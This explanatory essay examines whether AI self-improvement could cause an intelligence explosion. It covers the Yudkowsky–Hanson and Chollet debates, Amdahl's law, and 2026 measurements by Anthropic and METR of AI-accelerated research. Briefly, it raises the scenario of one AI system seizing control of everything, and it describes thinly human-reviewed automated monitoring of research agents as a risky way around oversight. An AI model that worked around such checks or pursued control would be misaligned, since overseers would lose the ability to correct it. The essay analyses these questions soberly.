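Some versions of this argument conclude that a single system would end up in control of everything. According to *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, that conclusion also requires self-improvement to be the fastest way to advance AI. If buying ideas and hardware from others works better, the leader has less of an advantage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) claims that AI able to accelerate research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years. This claim doesn't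 depend on one system becoming dominant.

### How fast returns can diminish

Yudkowsky explains the premise about returns with a quantity from nuclear physics, *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor leads to. For AI, *k* would be the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. Starting from one unit, the total after *n* rounds is

total improvement = 1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ

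| *k* | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | about 1,280 |
| 2 | 2,047 | about 2 × 10¹⁵ |

Below 1, the total approaches a limit of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*). In what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle, good ideas get harder to find so quickly that a system gains only the logarithm of its work. With base-2 logarithms, 1,000 units of work gain it 9.97 units. If it adds this gain to its effort and tries again, it gains 9.98, and further rounds never gain it noticeably more.

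If *k* is slightly above 1, progress resembles the growth of the world economy, which has been roughly exponential for decades. If *k* is well above 1, there is an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns is human evolution. Large gains in intelligence did not take exponentially more evolutionary effort, and people then produced science and computers even though, unlike an AI, they could not enlarge or speed up their own brains.

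The time each round takes also matters. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in 1942, *k* reached 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A few of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Without that delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Likewise, an AI that can improve itself by rewriting software would get through many more rounds in a year than one that has to wait for a new chip factory.

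The value of *k* may not stay constant. If it started at 1.5 and fell by 10% each round, the gains would grow for four rounds and then shrink. While they were happening, the first few rounds would look like the start of an explosion.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky had already debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", the idea that one AI system could improve so fast that it outgrew the rest of the world. Hanson thought a system's basic design mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components from many companies. When Yudkowsky pointed to the difference between human and chimpanzee brains, Hanson attributed much of the human advantage to culture, which lets people accumulate knowledge.

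The argument resumed after AlphaGo Zero learned Go from self-play alone. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted this as evidence for his side for three reasons. DeepMind discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, and the program played better without it. One laboratory did this with a fairly simple design, without drawing on a market of specialised parts. And in about two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human. No program had redesigned itself, so Yudkowsky concluded that very fast gains don't even require self-improvement.

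He accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system, in which a program can practise without outside information. He suggested Hanson could still argue that the real world contains facts that are very hard to learn, however fast a machine thinks. But if safety depended on that assumption, he wanted people to write it down and watch for evidence against it.

Hanson replied that the disagreement was about one system's abilities across tasks as varied as those of the whole economy. Programmers had long used simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to these tools but doubted that it was the last one needed. In his experience, software that handles many kinds of problem combines simple tools in complicated ways, and most of the work goes into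 the details. He therefore saw one strong program built around one tool as little evidence of what a broad system would need.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists evidence that would change Hanson's mind, including single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance and signs that human brains differ from those of other primates in some important part of their design.

Yudkowsky was right that a program can surpass accumulated human knowledge without much difficulty in a field with exact rules and unlimited practice, but, as Hanson argued, Go is a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Self-play had limits even in Go, where the later program KataGo never learned to defend its rings of stones reliably.

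Large language models are better evidence because they are much broader. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo observed that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models that beat many specialised programs using a simple standard design and a lot of computing power. Their success supports Yudkowsky's view on design. But these models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so they did not bypass accumulated knowledge as AlphaGo Zero had. No single company has moved far ahead of the others, either. By late 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all scored above 97% on ARC-AGI-3 when they could keep their reasoning between moves.

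### Why Chollet rejects the explosion

Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, does not believe that a very good learner would set off an intelligence explosion. He argued this in a 2017 essay, and Yudkowsky answered it almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

One of Chollet's reasons is that intelligence is always specialised. A human brain is adapted to a human body and a human upbringing. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days. He also cited the no-free-lunch theorem, according to which no method beats chance across all possible problems.

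Yudkowsky answered that the real world has patterns, and that some methods can pick up more of them than others. His example is a series of flips of a coin that may be biased. One program always gives heads a 73% chance. Another uses Laplace's rule:

chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (flips so far + 2)

If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the first program's estimate is exactly right from the start, while the second's reaches 72.5% after 73 heads in 100 flips. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, the second program's estimate will be about 8% after 100 flips, and the first's will still be 73%. A person is more general still, and can notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails, which Laplace's rule would miss. The theorem therefore fails as an objection. Chollet himself later based a test on much the same distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one.

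Chollet also argued that individual brains achieve little by themselves. Someone with great potential born 10,000 years ago would have had no books and few problems to work on, and people with very high IQs today don't take over the world. He concluded that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI over a long time, and that no single AI will be able to build a better one alone.

This is the weakest part of his case. Yudkowsky points out that all human brains have nearly the same design. Differences among people therefore reveal little about a system that is larger, faster or organised in another way. No one could invent Go strategy alone and then beat the champions, but AlphaGo Zero did it in three days. People also combine their efforts badly. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with help from four chess masters.

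Chollet's best argument is that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. He makes it in AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, where he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real. His main example is science, which ought to speed up its own progress, yet in his judgement physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. As knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and work in narrower fields.

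Yudkowsky broadly agrees that recent science has been slow, but he blames human institutions and the need to teach each new person from scratch, whereas a computer system could copy what it knows. He cites the exponential growth of the world economy against the claim that self-improving processes grow only linearly, and this does refute the claim. However, economic growth of that kind is the middle case in his own 2013 paper, with *k* just above 1, so it isn't evidence for an explosion.

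He also offers a rough guess that progress might be 50 times as fast if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but still had to use ordinary computers. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much of AI research is spent thinking and how much waiting for computers, which neither of them could measure in 2017.

### Measurements from inside Anthropic

By 2026, AI companies had begun to collect data on this question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring it requires direct evidence from inside the companies. This argument applies to ARC-AGI-3 as much as to a coding test.

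In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models do. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, the index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without a human. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work had reached AL5.

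Anthropic estimated these shares from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such estimates and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries risks. The share of work is also a poor measure of speed. A company can hand a quarter of its tasks to AI without finishing anything sooner if those tasks weren't causing the delays.

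Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how delays elsewhere limit the benefit:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the time spent on the part being improved, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. If writing code takes half the time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit. As Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint, just as Chollet would have expected.

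In July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and engineers and did not cross the company's threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. Outsiders had reason to be wary of Anthropic's assessments, because in May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a small staff survey with imprecise questions, and it did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating all of it.

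METR then did its own investigation, using employee interviews and internal data that Anthropic gave it over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people still directed the research.

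Employees who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though METR itself had criticised Anthropic for relying on this kind of survey. The 12-fold figure and a doubling in the pace of progress can both be roughly right if AI leaves much of the work untouched. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and didn't change the other half, the work overall would go about 1.8 times as fast.

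METR's figure is evidence that AI is speeding up AI development, but it has three limits:

- It comes from benchmark scores. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* specifies that the doubling concerns "well specified tasks". If Anthropic got better at preparing models for such tasks, their scores would rise faster even if their ability to learn did not.
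- Outsiders can't check the reasoning in full. Anthropic removed details that it considered commercially sensitive or useful to anyone else trying to go faster, as its co-founder Sam McCandlish explains in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's own staff also disagreed on some points.
- A faster pace does not establish that *k* is above 1. If progress settled at twice the old pace, AI would have provided a large boost without any explosion. Evidence of an explosion would be a pace that kept rising because of what each new model contributed.

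Estimates of the speed-up have risen, partly because the data improved. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later estimate was about 1.7, and adding unreleased internal models raised it to 1.9, so at least that last increase reflects better data rather than a faster pace. Zvi also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

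METR saw no sign of bottlenecks large enough to prevent further progress. That counts against Chollet's view, but it is hard to judge how strongly because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Companies can also remove some bottlenecks by taking people out of the process. Anthropic's monitoring software analysed more than a billion decisions by its research and engineering agents in August, while only about 50 cases a week went to a human reviewer. Yudkowsky predicted that intelligent agents would find ways around obstacles. Automating the checks on AI is one such way, but it is risky.

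### GPT-5.6 Sol and the model it trained

GPT-5.6 Sol is a good case for comparing a model's test score with its research work. In July 2026, it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official harness. According to Alberto, OpenAI said in a livestream that Sol had "autonomously post-trained" Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family. Post-training follows a model's initial training on a large body of text, and uses examples and feedback to make it follow instructions and solve problems. Alberto asks how a model that can do this could fail at the games in ARC-AGI-3, which he thinks most people would win fairly easily.

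The test conditions explain part of it, since Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled once it could keep its earlier reasoning. Sol presumably had that kind of memory when it trained Luna. But even with that memory, it scored below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, so the conditions can't explain all of it.

Alberto quotes the ARC Prize team's finding that Sol nearly always worked out a game's basic mechanics and then lost while planning or carrying out its moves. When a game required longer chains of reasoning, Sol could no longer combine what it had learned into a working plan. Understanding the rules adds little to a score based on completed levels and move counts. An engineer's assistant with the same weakness could keep its plan in a file, run each step as code and check the result before going on.

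The two tasks are also very different. Researchers have published a great deal about post-training, and Sol's training data probably included much of it, whereas ARC-AGI-3's designers try to make games unlike anything a model has encountered. A failed training run costs money, but the model can look at the measurements and try again, while every wasted move in the game permanently lowers the score.

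OpenAI's phrase omits the most important facts about what Sol did. Sol did real research if it devised a new method that made Luna better, but it may have done little more than operate the equipment and fix errors if engineers had already chosen the data, the goals and the training program. To find out, OpenAI could give Sol and a team of engineers the same untrained model, the same computing budget and a goal that neither had worked on before, then compare the results on tasks that neither had seen.

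If the claim is true even in its weaker sense, a model can score low on ARC-AGI-3 and still do useful work on AI development. Post-training another model with known methods may not require much learning, so this would not show that the test measures learning badly. The score underestimated what Sol could do with a memory, and the test was not designed to measure how well a model does familiar engineering.

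### Poor learners that still help

A system can fail a broad test of learning and still contribute to the next generation of AI. RAND's *How AI Can Automate AI Research and Development* (2024) explains why this is likely. AI advances mostly through experiments, and many of the tasks involved are easy to specify and have easily measured results, which are the conditions in which training works best. In Patel's 2025 interview *How Does Claude 4 Think*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that reinforcement learning could bring language models to expert level given the right feedback, but that this had been shown conclusively only in competitive programming and mathematics.

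A program that could only speed up the low-level code on AI chips would be unable to play hidden-rule games, but if it made training 20% faster, its developers could run 20% more experiments in the same time. A chess engine provides no such speedup, so a narrow system's field can matter more than how narrow the system is.

The benefits run out, however, because each chip has a maximum speed and the program can't learn to do anything else. Chollet's point about bottlenecks therefore gives a reason to care about general learning ability. Suppose a project spends 50% of its time on coding, 30% on designing experiments and 20% on reviewing results. A coding specialist that works ten times as fast as people speeds up the project by a factor of 1.8, and one that works a hundred times as fast by a factor of only 2.0. A system that works ten times as fast but can also learn to design experiments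 at that speed speeds up the project by a factor of 3.6. If it learns to review results as well, the factor is 10.

Passing a learning test would be evidence that a system can move on to the next bottleneck in this way. How strong that evidence is depends on whether people prepared the system for the test, and on how closely learning a small game in a few hundred moves is related to learning a research field over months. Unlike the ARC games, research often has no clear goal, and repeating an action often gives a different result.

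Even a perfect test of learning would bear mainly on the premise that the system can do AI research. If the four premises were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of all four being true would be about 6%. A test that proved the system could do the research would raise that chance to 12.5%, and the remaining uncertainty would be about how quickly returns diminish and what else slows the work down.

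Researchers could test the connection more directly by comparing two models with similar coding scores, one of which does much better on private hidden-rule games. They would give both models the same computing budget and the same unsolved research problems, including some with no ready-made measure of success. If the better learner made no more progress than the other, its higher game score would be a poor guide to what it could contribute to AI development.
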